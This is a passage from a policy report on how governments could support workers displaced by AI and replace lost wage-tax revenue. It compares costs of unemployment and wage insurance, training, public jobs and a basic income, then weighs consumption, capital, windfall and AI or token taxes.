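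Paying unemployment benefits for longer can keep people out of work longer. Dynan and colleagues cite Marinescu and Skandalis (2021), who found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near an end. But they also cite Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018), who showed that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce. If ten people apply for one job, an applicant who tries harder mostly gets it instead of someone else, so a drop in searching reduces total employment less than it would if jobs were plentiful.

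Many people without work get no unemployment insurance. To qualify, workers must have earned enough over a period of generally 12 months and be actively looking for work, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Those rules exclude most graduates who were never hired, as well as most contractors and gig workers. The Wyden bill would create a separate allowance for people whom unemployment insurance excludes, but it is hard to decide whether a delivery driver with half as many orders as last year counts as unemployed.

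Losing a job can also mean losing health insurance, which Edwards (2026) calls the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment programme in the United States. A laid-off worker can usually stay on her former employer's plan, but she has to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as her own. If family cover costs $2,000 a month, it takes nearly all the income from a $500 weekly benefit. Loa, Rosin and Sheiner (2026), in *Hutchins Roundup*, summarise research which found that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded public and subsidised insurance, has reduced the number of people who lose cover when they lose their jobs. The government pays for much of that protection, so a budget for AI job losses should include it.

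### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a new job, even if it pays far less than the old one. Wage insurance covers part of the difference in pay. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress let TAA lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 30, 2022, can claim it.

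The scheme paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years. Suppose a worker who earned $80,000 takes a job at $50,000. With no cap on the payment, she gets $15,000 a year, which raises her annual income to $65,000 before tax. The payments end after two years, when she has received $30,000, and her income falls to her $50,000 wage.

Capping the payments makes the scheme cheaper. Litan (2016), in *Wage insurance*, suggested paying workers half of their lost wages, up to $200 a week. Someone whose pay fell from $800 to $400 a week would get the full $200, and the worker in the example would get $10,400 a year instead of $15,000. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposed transition insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

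The best evidence on wage insurance comes from a study of TAA by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, summarised in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). They compared workers just above and just below the qualifying age of 50. They also compared the same age groups among workers whose TAA applications had failed, to rule out the effects of other programmes that treat people over 50 differently.

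Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, or 26 percent, mainly because they went back to work sooner. By the fourth year they were no more likely to be employed than ineligible workers. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study in Virginia, also found higher employment in the short run, and long-run results that may be similar to those of training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

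The three economists estimate that the scheme more than paid for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising tax revenue. A similar scheme for well-paid professionals might not pay for itself. At a tax rate of 25 percent, $18,000 of extra earnings brings in $4,500, and three fewer months of unemployment benefits save about $6,500, so the government breaks even only if payments and running costs average no more than about $11,000 per eligible worker. An uncapped scheme for laid-off lawyers and software developers could easily cost more than that.

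It's also unclear how well the results would hold up if AI displaced many people at once. When jobs are scarce, a worker with wage insurance may take a job that someone without it would have got. Comparing workers on either side of an age limit can't show whether total employment rose.

Solon and Gramm (2026), in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets have failed before and that a large expansion could idle millions of workers. That is a reasonable worry about very long unemployment benefits, but a poor argument against wage insurance, which people get only if they work. A fairer objection to wage insurance is that two people in the same job at the same pay would receive different amounts because one used to earn more.

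### Training

Many of the AI job-loss bills in Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net for workers* (2026). Relative to GDP, US public spending on training and employment services is currently less than a fifth of the average among advanced economies.

Katz and colleagues (2022), whom Dynan and colleagues cite, found few cases in which US government programmes produced large, lasting gains in earnings. But they found that earnings rose substantially and stayed higher for participants in sector-focused programmes, which train people for industries where local employers are hiring. These programmes screen applicants first, teach both job-specific and social skills, and offer other support during the course. The screening makes it risky to assume that everyone AI displaces would do as well.

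Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied 20 years of TAA cases. Government investigators decided which groups of workers qualified, and some approved more cases than others. Because cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. In the 2022 version of the study, which Dynan and colleagues cite, support raised earnings over the following decade, but the effect on yearly earnings faded towards the end. Hyman suggests it faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. AI could make new skills obsolete sooner, which is a reason to prefer short courses that people can repeat. TAA also combined training with longer unemployment benefits, so the gains can't all be credited to the training.

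A shortage of training places would be a serious constraint. Training half of the 1.7 million people displaced each year in the gradual stress test would take more than 20 times as many places as the main federal programme filled in its 2024 programme year. Supporting people while they train would also add more to the budget than tuition. If a course costs $10,000 and the trainee gets 26 extra weeks of benefits at $500 a week, the benefits come to $13,000 and the total to $23,000.

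### Why it is hard to limit help to AI job losses

A government might save money by limiting help to people who lost their jobs because of AI, but tests of why someone lost a job can be unreliable. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes such a limit for its "AI Adjustment Insurance", which combines longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The Wyden bill's Transition Wages would also depend on the cause of the job loss. Under TAA, whether workers got help depended partly on which investigator handled their case, and Hyman's method works only because investigators disagreed.

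AI would be harder to identify than foreign trade as the cause of a layoff. Imports leave customs records, but AI can destroy jobs at companies that don't use it. Suppose one accounting firm adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins half of a rival's clients. The rival then lays off ten people. They lost their jobs because of AI, but an investigator who visited the rival would find no AI there. A third firm might cut staff because of high interest rates and blame AI so that its former employees get more money.

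The test could also seem unfair, because a bookkeeper who lost her job to AI would get help, while one who lost an identical job to ordinary software or her employer's bankruptcy would not.

Covering everyone avoids these disputes but greatly increases the number of people who could claim. If 1 percent of employed people lose their jobs each month, the total is nearly 20 million a year, about 12 times the number AI displaces in the gradual stress test. Dynan and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, limiting wage insurance to people affected by significant structural changes. Evidence of such a change could be a mass layoff, falling employment in an occupation, or a large pay cut in the new job. A rule based on pay cuts looks easiest to run, because employers already report wages to the tax authorities.

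### Public jobs

If there are too few jobs, better-trained applicants mostly compete with one another. The government could instead create jobs itself. US unemployment stayed above 14 percent every year from 1931 to 1940, and Dynan and colleagues report that the Works Progress Administration and the Civilian Conservation Corps each employed about 3 million people, when the labour force was about 50 million. The Corps' figure is a total over nine years, so far fewer people worked for it at any one time. Three million was 6 percent of the labour force, and the same share today would be about 10 million people.

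Most 1930s-style building projects would not work now, because construction needs more skilled workers and equipment than it did then. Dynan and colleagues look for work that gives people a sense of purpose, doesn't replace many private jobs, and can be done by many people without long training or expensive equipment. They think caring for children and older people could qualify. An ageing population will need more care, and many families won't be able to afford it.

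Suppose each job pays $40,000 a year, and payroll tax, supervision and equipment add 30 percent. Each job then costs $52,000 a year, twice as much as paying an unemployed person $500 a week. In return, the public gets a year of care, and the government gets some of the money back in tax.

A public jobs programme could fail in several ways. Some displaced workers wouldn't want to be carers or wouldn't be good at it. Subsidised care could put private carers out of work. People might also stay in public jobs after private employers started hiring again, especially if those jobs paid well. Edwards suggests letting people choose a public job instead of unemployment benefits, for example in an expanded AmeriCorps, the national service programme. That would be a cheap way to find out how many people want such jobs.

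### Subsidies, shorter weeks and earlier retirement

A government could instead pay private companies to hire. How well this works depends heavily on how many people would have found jobs without it. Suppose the government pays an employer $10,000 for each displaced worker it hires:

| Of 100 displaced workers | Jobs are plentiful | Jobs are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Find work without the subsidy | 92 | 30 |
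| Find work with the subsidy | 96 | 50 |
| Total subsidy | $960,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per additional job | $240,000 | $25,000 |

With these invented numbers, the same subsidy wastes money in the first case but costs less than a public job in the second. The example illustrates why a hiring subsidy works better in a lasting shortage of work than in a gradual transition.

Beginners might be an exception. Dynan and colleagues point out that junior jobs are partly training, and that companies provide too little of it because trained workers often leave for other employers. If AI does the routine work that used to make beginners worth employing, companies may train even fewer. Subsidising junior posts would help the group whose employment has fallen most clearly.

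Abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing anyone by roughly 15 percent, but it would cost about $1.8 trillion a year at 2026 levels and save few jobs where AI is much cheaper than people. In the first section's example, where the worker costs $100,000 and the AI service $30,000, the worker would still cost about $86,000 without payroll tax, and the company would still choose AI. Exempting only the first $20,000 of everyone's pay would cost about $500 billion and concentrate the help on low-paid jobs. Either change would weaken the link between the taxes people pay and the Social Security benefits they earn, and that link is a large part of why the programme is so popular.

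A shorter work week spreads the remaining work among more people. If AI takes over 10 percent of the work at a company with 100 employees, the company could cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 36 instead of laying off 10 people. But their pay would fall by 10 percent unless someone made up the difference. If the government replaced half of the lost pay across the economy, it would spend about $635 billion a year.

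Germany used a similar scheme, Kurzarbeit, in the 2008 financial crisis, and AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits it with helping the country avoid a rise in unemployment. That crisis was temporary, and companies wanted the same workers back afterwards. If AI has permanently taken over a task, paying people to stay in the job only delays the loss. A displaced bookkeeper also cannot fill the four hours a week that a nurse gives up, because nursing requires different training.

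Earlier retirement has a precedent too, since Social Security was created in the 1930s partly to encourage older workers to leave and free up jobs for younger ones. Congress could lower the age for a full pension from 67 back to 65. If about 8 million Americans are 65 or 66 and 30 percent of them work, this could open at most 2.4 million jobs, and only if all of those workers retired and employers replaced them. At $24,000 each, their pensions would cost $58 billion a year. The total would be much higher, because millions of people who would have retired anyway would also get larger pensions.

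Early retirement might do more for people who are already out of work. In a German study by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), which Dynan and colleagues cite, long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while employed people's satisfaction hardly changed. Hetschko and colleagues think this is because society expects people to work only until retirement age. An early pension may therefore be better for a displaced 63-year-old than repeated training courses, although the government would lose any future tax from her work.

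### The gross and net cost of a UBI

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular amount, with no work or income test. Dynan and colleagues consider a payment of $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Paying that to about 340 million people would cost $5.1 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

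That gross cost overstates the burden if the government taxes the money back from people who don't need it. The next table divides the population into five groups of 68 million people each and uses invented incomes. Everyone repays 20 cents for each dollar of other income, up to the full $15,000, which they reach at an income of $75,000.

| Group | Average other income | Amount repaid | Amount kept |
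|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $5,000 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| Second | $20,000 | $4,000 | $11,000 |
| Third | $40,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Fourth | $65,000 | $13,000 | $2,000 |
| Richest fifth | $150,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

The government gets back $2.8 trillion, leaving a net cost of $2.3 trillion that it would have to cover with other taxes, borrowing or spending cuts. A higher repayment rate would lower the net cost but reduce the reward for working. At 50 cents per dollar earned, the net cost falls to $1.2 trillion, but someone who takes a $20,000 job gains only $10,000 before any other tax.

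Replacing existing benefits with a UBI would save more, but would leave people who rely on them worse off. The average Social Security pension is more than one and a half times the $15,000 payment, so a retiree with an average pension would lose over a third of it. Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), cited in the same review, find that a UBI would send a much larger share of support to people who are not old, disabled or raising children than current programmes do. It would also send much more to middle-income households than to poor ones.

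### What cash experiments can show

People may work less if they receive money unconditionally. Dynan and colleagues cite several studies that find modest to moderate reductions in work, including an experiment by Vivalt and colleagues (2026) that gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu concludes from earlier research that such effects are generally small.

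A permanent national UBI could have larger effects. Someone who knows the payments will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job, but she might leave it if they continued for life. Jones and Marinescu (2022) studied the permanent dividend that Alaska pays all its residents from a public oil fund. But the dividend is far smaller than $15,000 a year, so neither case involves a payment that is both large and permanent.

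Experiments also leave out the taxes that would pay for a UBI, so participants don't face a new 20 percent tax on their earnings. A trial with a few thousand people is too small to change wages or rents, as a national scheme might. Economists who have tried to include these effects in models of the whole economy have reached different conclusions.

If there were a lasting shortage of jobs, a reduction in work would matter less, because an unemployed person could take the job of someone who quit. The experiments are therefore least useful for predicting the cost of a UBI while most people still have jobs, when lost work would reduce output and tax revenue most.

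### Whether people want jobs or cash

Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. Asked how people should get an income, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job for anyone who wants one and 31 percent chose a UBI. Another 6 percent wanted no general government support, and 24 percent weren't sure. Two-thirds thought such a world would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity.

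In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti concludes that policymakers should study a jobs guarantee more seriously. He reports that Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters preferred a jobs guarantee, while consistent Democrats leaned towards a UBI. But neither option had majority support, and the survey question didn't mention cost. The question also described a far more extreme situation than the 10 percent stress test, so the answers are weak evidence of what voters would want in a milder one.

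Time's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports a similar preference in a smaller survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, with 52 percent favoring guaranteed jobs and 39 percent guaranteed income. People's reasons differ widely. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 75 percent of participants in Indonesia agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with 10 percent of Buddhist participants.

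Work seems to provide something that money doesn't. Hussam and colleagues (2022), whom Dynan and colleagues cite, ran an experiment with refugees from Myanmar. Employment improved the refugees' wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. A refugee camp offers few other ways to spend the day, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

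### Costs if 10 percent of workers are displaced

The costs below assume that AI displaces 17 million Americans who earned an average of about $75,000. All of them qualify for benefits of $500 a week and collect them until they run out. As in the gradual case in the third section, 92 percent return to work at 11 percent lower pay. Half of the displaced workers retrain. The dollar amounts don't grow with inflation, and they exclude health insurance and tax paid on the benefits.

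Some programmes cost the government money once for each displaced worker:

| Programme | Cost per recipient | Total | Per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, 26 weeks | $13,000 | $221 billion | $22 billion |
| Unemployment insurance, 52 weeks | $26,000 | $442 billion | $44 billion |
| Training, with 26 weeks of extra benefits | $23,000 | $196 billion | $20 billion |
| Wage insurance for two years, all ages | $8,250 | $129 billion | $13 billion |
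| Hiring subsidy of $10,000 | $10,000 | $156 billion | $16 billion |

The wage insurance figure is probably too low. If one worker's pay falls by 30 percent and another's rises by 8 percent, the average cut is 11 percent, but the government pays half of the 30 percent loss and gets nothing back from the worker who gained. The cost would then be more than a third higher than an estimate based on the average cut.

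Programmes for a lasting shortage of work cost money every year:

| Programme | People supported | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public jobs for the 8 percent who would otherwise stop working for good | 1.4 million | $71 billion |
| The same, if 26 percent would stop | 4.4 million | $230 billion |
| Public jobs for everyone displaced | 17 million | $884 billion |
| Shorter weeks, with half the lost pay replaced | All workers | $635 billion |
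| Abolishing payroll taxes | All workers | $1.8 trillion |
| $15,000 a year for displaced workers only | 17 million | $255 billion |
| UBI of $15,000, before any repayment | Everyone | $5.1 trillion |
| UBI of $15,000, after repayment at 20 cents per dollar | Everyone | $2.6 trillion |

The UBI's net cost rises by $255 billion because 17 million displaced workers who would have repaid the full $15,000 now keep it. Paying $15,000 only to displaced workers would also cost $255 billion. About 90 percent of the UBI's net cost goes to people whom AI has not displaced. This makes it a very expensive way to replace lost wages, though it could be worthwhile for reducing poverty or sharing AI's gains widely.

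Marinescu proposes starting with adjustment insurance and making an income guarantee the main support only if joblessness proves widespread and persistent, to avoid committing to the cost of a guarantee too early. If displacement is gradual, training, wage insurance and 52 weeks of unemployment insurance would together cost about $77 billion a year, or roughly 0.25 percent of GDP. Adding public jobs for the 1.4 million people who would otherwise stop working would bring the total to about $150 billion a year by the end of the decade.

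A recession would concentrate those costs in a short period. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. If 90 percent of the 17 million lost their jobs in one year, 26 weeks of unemployment insurance alone would cost about $200 billion.

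## Which taxes could replace taxes on wages

When AI moves income from workers to owners, a government can raise taxes on the remaining wages or tax something else. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate that higher wage taxes could make up for a moderate fall in the labour share, but not for an extreme one.

### The ceiling on wage taxes

A higher tax on pay collects more from each dollar earned, but people also work less, so above a certain rate revenue falls. Let a be the capital share of income and e the responsiveness of labour supply, meaning the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent. Then:

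tax rate on pay that raises the most = 1 ÷ (1 + e × (1 − a))

most that wage taxes can raise, as a share of output = (1 − a) ÷ (1 + e × (1 − a))

The second result is the first multiplied by the labour share. With e at 0.5:

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that wage taxes can raise | Growth in output needed to raise as much money as in the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% of output | – |
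| 80% | 91% | 18% of output | 2.5 times |
| 95% | 98% | 5% of output | 9.5 times |

Wage taxes could still bring in more dollars than they do now if AI made the economy large enough. Korinek and Lockwood leave open whether total pay would rise or fall. They expect pressure for other taxes either way, because inequality would grow as labour's share of income fell.

The choice of e matters less as the labour share shrinks. For values of e between 0.25 and 1, the ceiling ranges from 38 to 52 percent of output in the first row, but only from 17 to 19 percent in the second.

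No government should plan to tax at the ceiling. At the 77 percent rate in the first row, output would be about a third lower than with no tax on pay. The formula also leaves out people who relabel their pay as profit, which business owners would do far more often if wages were taxed much more than dividends.

US federal taxes on labour raise about 12 percent of GDP, an average rate of roughly 20 percent on labour income. If labour's share of GDP fell from 57 to 20 percent, raising the same revenue as a share of GDP would take a rate of 58 percent. If it fell to about 12 percent, the rate would have to be about 100 percent.

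### How much a ministry would have to replace

The gap is much smaller in the 10 percent stress test. If none of the displaced workers found new jobs, the federal government would lose $95 billion a year with monopoly AI prices and $350 billion with at-cost pricing, according to the rough estimates in the fifth section. The next table gives the tax rates that would fill each gap if nobody changed their behaviour. The $500 billion of AI sales is a round number for illustration.

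| Tax | Rate to raise $95 billion | Rate to raise $350 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer spending | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Two-thirds of consumer spending | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Corporate profits, now taxed at 21% | 25% | 37% |
| AI sales of $500 billion | 19% | 70% |

The corporate rates are based on profits staying at their 2025 level. Monopoly pricing would raise profits, so a smaller rate increase would be enough. Profits would shrink if companies priced at cost, and even a 37 percent rate would then be too low. Consumption tax revenue would fall much less in that case, because customers would spend most of what they saved from lower prices.

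### Taxing what people spend

As long as people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on a consumption tax, such as a VAT. People pay it when they spend money from any source, including wages, dividends and savings. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of 37.5 percent could replace all federal, state and local taxes in the United States. Those taxes raise about 25 percent of GDP, and consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so the rate is 25 ÷ 66.7. The rate applies to the price before tax, so a $100 purchase would cost $137.50.

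A consumption tax also falls on wealth that people already have. At a tax rate of about 37.5 percent, a retiree with $1 million in savings could buy only what $727,000 buys without the tax, a loss of 27 percent. A worker's pay would lose the same share of its buying power. Korinek and Lockwood show that a consumption tax at a constant rate t has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, both at the rate t ÷ (1 + t).

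That equivalence explains why they prefer a steady consumption tax to a tax on the return on savings. Someone who saves $100 at 5 percent can buy 5 percent more a year later, with or without the consumption tax. A 20 percent tax on the return cuts that gain to 4 percent. The loss compounds, so after 30 years the saver has 25 percent less than she would have without the tax. A tax on returns therefore discourages long-term saving in particular.

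Retirees could fairly object to a consumption tax because they paid income tax when they earned their savings and would pay again when they spent them. Many people would also buy cars and furniture before the tax took effect if they knew about it in advance. Phasing it in slowly would be gentler on savers but would give them more time to avoid it.

The tax also takes a larger share of income from the poor. A household that earns $30,000 and spends all of it would pay about $8,200, or 27 percent of its income. One that earns $1 million and spends $300,000 would pay $82,000, or 8 percent. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by using the revenue for an equal payment to everyone, which makes the system as a whole progressive. To fund existing services as well as an $8,200 payment to each of about 130 million households, the government would need a rate above 40 percent. The burden on the poor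 matters less at the small rates that would fill the gap in the stress test.

A tax on spending collects little from wealth that nobody spends. A billionaire with $10 billion who spends $50 million a year would pay about $14 million a year, or 0.14 percent of the fortune. The tax eventually due grows as the untouched wealth grows, but the government may never collect much of it, because the owner may spend the money abroad or the family may never spend most of it.

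People can also avoid a consumption tax by paying in cash, buying abroad or passing off private purchases as business costs. Some avoidance is legal. In an example from Korinek and Lockwood, the tax makes dishwashers more expensive but doesn't apply to washing up by hand, so more people wash up by hand. The waste from such choices rises roughly with the square of the tax rate, so it is about three and a half times as large at 37.5 percent as at 20 percent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think it may become worthwhile to tax some goods more than others, such as those used alongside untaxed activities.

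Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a reply to an earlier draft, doubts that such fine-tuning would be worthwhile. Weinzierl argues that if AI makes a country very rich, the consumption tax it needs will be low and the distortions small. Weinzierl also points out that tax relief for retirement saving already makes the US income tax work much like a consumption tax for most households.

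### Profits, capital gains and wealth

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can always do better by replacing a tax on the normal return on capital with a higher consumption tax. But this assumes it can raise the consumption tax without limit. If evasion or politics limits the rate, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile, because a small one reduces inequality while barely discouraging saving. The case against taxing capital is therefore weaker in the United States, which has no VAT, than the main result suggests.

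The least disruptive way to collect more tax is to end existing tax breaks. ITEP wants Congress to end several for capital gains, so that wealthy shareholders no longer pay less on investment income than other people pay on wages. If shareholders paid 25.9 percent on profits above the normal return, instead of the 9 percent that Dynan and colleagues assume, the combined tax on those profits would rise from 28 to 41 percent. The overall rate on AI's capital income would rise from 15 to about 20 percent. In the stress test with monopoly pricing, that would raise roughly $90 billion a year, enough to cover almost all of the $95 billion loss.

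To collect that much, Congress would have to tax gains every year instead of at sale, and include pension funds. If Congress only raised the rate on sales, many owners would keep their shares until they die, when the income tax on the gain disappears. Ending that exemption would make the higher rate much more effective.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that how a country taxes capital matters more for its debt than whether it taxes AI. The article relies on a projection by Dynan and colleagues in which a higher tax rate on AI's gains brings debt below today's level. The article is right about the direction, but the projection has the omissions covered in the sixth section and also assumes that a higher tax would not slow investment.

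Companies also get tax reliefs, including deductions for equipment and for interest. Suppose a company borrows to buy the $100,000 server from the fifth section, and the server returns exactly the 5 percent that lenders charge. Because the company deducts the full price at once, it needs to borrow only $79,000. It then deducts the $3,950 of interest as well. Before tax, the server earns just enough to cover its cost, but the interest deduction leaves the company about $830 better off. Korinek and Lockwood note that combining the two deductions can turn the tax on borrowed investment into a subsidy. Ending the interest deduction would remove the subsidy without taxing the normal return. The law already limits this deduction for large companies, so the gain in revenue would depend on how many companies are below the limit.

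Price and Suresh recommend shifting federal revenue towards corporate and excise taxes, and stopping companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. If a company earns $1 billion in the United States and pays $800 million of it to its foreign subsidiary to use an AI model, its US corporate tax falls from $210 million to $42 million, though minimum taxes recover part of the difference. Raising the corporate rate without this reform would make moving intellectual property abroad more profitable.

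Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a corporate tax with higher rates for larger profits, since profits may concentrate in a few highly automated companies. Companies could respond by splitting up on paper, so the rate would have to apply to a whole corporate group. The tax would also require governments to agree on how to share the revenue, and talks on much smaller reforms have stalled.

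The largest recent test of a wealth tax was in California. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to fund health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in the count reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). The union behind the measure estimated it would raise $100 billion and plans to try again in 2028. But voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo that ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

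Opponents warned that the tax would drive billionaires out of a state that relies heavily on the income tax they pay. The vote doesn't show whether they were right. A one-time tax on people who lived in the state on a past date still applies to those who leave afterwards, but some might leave because they expect a second one. If the state invested the $100 billion at 4 percent, it would earn $4 billion a year. If billionaires pay $8 billion a year in state income tax, those paying more than half of it would have to leave for good before California lost money overall. Capital flight is a smaller danger for the federal government, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

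California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and other opponents also argued that a one-time tax wouldn't fix the state's finances. The same objection applies to using a one-time tax to replace lost wage taxes, because the loss recurs every year.

Voters elsewhere were more willing to tax high incomes than wealth. ABC News reports that Washington voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and that Colorado adopted graduated rates that reach 8.4 percent. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on incomes above $1 million. These taxes don't reach the rise in value of shares that a founder hasn't sold, and much of the gain from AI could take that form.

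### Land and market power

A tax on rent discourages almost nothing, because the owner would do the same thing without the extra profit. Land is the standard example. Suppose a plot without buildings earns $50,000 a year and sells for $1 million. If the government takes half of the $50,000, the plot is still there and a tenant will pay the same for it, so the owner bears the whole tax. The price falls to about $500,000, and someone who bought the plot the week before loses about half of what she paid. Such losses are a large part of why governments use this tax much less than economists recommend. Assessors would also have to separate the value of the land from the value of any building on it.

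Korinek and Lockwood list other things in fixed supply that AI could make more valuable, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and the rare earth deposits used in computing hardware. They warn that some of these only look fixed. A heavy tax on known mineral deposits, for example, would discourage companies from searching for new ones.

Taxing the rents of a dominant AI company is harder, because high profits may be the reward for an investment that could have failed. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in AI. Nine lose everything and one ends up worth $12 billion, so investors as a group gain $2 billion. A 50 percent windfall tax on the winner's $11 billion gain takes $5.5 billion and turns the group's gain into a loss of $3.5 billion. Investors who expected that tax would not have funded any of the ten. If the government also covers half of the $9 billion in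 losses, it collects $1 billion net and investors keep the other $1 billion. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments struggle to treat gains and losses equally. Paying billions to failed AI companies would be hard to defend in an election.

Price and Suresh suggest regulation, special taxes or nationalisation if a few companies make windfall profits from replacing workers. Competition policy that lowers AI prices would also reduce these profits, so a finance ministry shouldn't count on both lower prices and large revenue from a windfall tax.

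### Robots, computing power and tokens

Several proposals would tax AI itself. AI companies often charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, so a token tax is roughly a sales tax on AI. Governments could also tax robots, the computing power that companies buy, or the electricity that data centres use. The next table draws on Korinek and Lockwood and on Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

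| Tax on | What it discourages | How companies could avoid it | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Investment in machines | Relabel the machine | The robot's owner |
| Computing power bought from data centres | Training and using AI | Build their own data centres | AI developers and other customers |
| Tokens | Using AI, but not training it | Run their own models | Users |
| Data-centre electricity and water | All computing, including non-AI work | Move to another state or country | Data-centre operators |

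Whoever pays first will usually pass on at least part of the cost through higher prices.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI as part of taxing consumption. The tax would apply to AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaner, but not to AI that a business uses to produce something else. Suppose a company can do a job with AI for $90 or in another way for $100. A 20 percent tax on business use raises the cost of AI to $108, so the company chooses the $100 method. The economy uses an extra $10 of resources and the government collects nothing. If the government taxes the finished product instead, the company keeps the cheaper method and the government gets its revenue. A VAT already works like this, because businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy.

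The argument is weaker when the tax system already favours AI. The worker from earlier sections costs her employer $100,000 with payroll tax and $85,800 without it. An AI service at $90,000 costs more than she does before tax, but the company still saves $10,000 by switching. A 12 percent tax on the service would raise its price to $100,800, and the company would keep her. If the service cost $30,000, the company would switch despite the tax. A low token tax thus protects jobs mainly where AI is little or no more efficient than the worker, which is where the economy loses least by keeping her.

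In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, suggests a tax on AI tokens that starts low and rises gradually, and a tax credit for companies that train their workers. The company could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker stays employed, even at another firm. He expects payments to foreign AI providers to be harder to track, but not impossible.

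A proposal in The American Prospect would tax AI providers, at a higher rate for AI that big corporations use. Unlike a corporate tax, it would raise money even if employers cut jobs before AI companies made a profit. A corporation could try to get the lower rate by buying its AI through a smaller firm, so the government would have to trace who ultimately used it.

A tax on business use of AI can have other purposes. *The AI Layoff Trap* uses one to correct for the sales that other firms lose when a company lays off workers. Korinek and Lockwood also cite Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), in which a tax on labour-replacing technology steers inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. That steering no longer helps once AI can do nearly all work better than people. The disagreement over taxing business use is therefore partly about timing, because the case for the tax is strongest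 while many workers can still compete closely with AI.

A tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million but add only 4 percent to the price of one that costs $25, which would push customers towards the more expensive model. AI companies could also reduce what they owe by packing more text into each token. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid both problems, but it wouldn't work for a company that runs its own AI, because there is no purchase to tax.

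Faivre and Cen find that almost any legal definition of AI invites tax avoidance. A law that taxes AI developers has to specify whether a hospital that adapts an existing model counts as one. If the law taxes only large models, companies will build models just below the limit. They suggest taxing things that are easier to observe, such as electricity or profits above a threshold, or applying the AI tax to any company that advertises its product as AI. The advertising rule would be easy to administer, but companies could avoid the tax by no longer using the word "AI" in their advertising.

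South Korea's "robot tax", often cited as the first in the world, avoids much of this problem because it is a cut to a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, not a tax on robots. Cutting such a credit by 2 percentage points, for example, would add $2,000 to the cost of a $100,000 machine. Faivre and Cen mention research suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The Korean case is weak evidence for taxing AI software, however, because tax officials already had a list of equipment that qualified for the credit.

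Opponents also say that AI taxes would slow innovation and push companies abroad. Slower growth would reduce revenue from other taxes. A 10 percent tax on $500 billion of AI sales would raise $50 billion a year. If it lowered growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years, GDP would end up about 1 percent smaller, and the government would lose slightly more than $50 billion a year in other revenue. A 10 percent tax seems unlikely to slow growth that much, because the slowdown would cancel all the growth that CBO expects from AI over the decade. The 70 percent rate needed to fill the larger gap in the stress test could easily do so.

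### If AI systems come to absorb most resources

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy further in the future, in which AI systems, or a few owners who already consume all they want, reinvest most of what AI produces. Wages are close to zero and people's spending is a small share of output, so taxes on wages and consumption raise little revenue relative to output. The government then has to tax AI capital directly, including its normal return.

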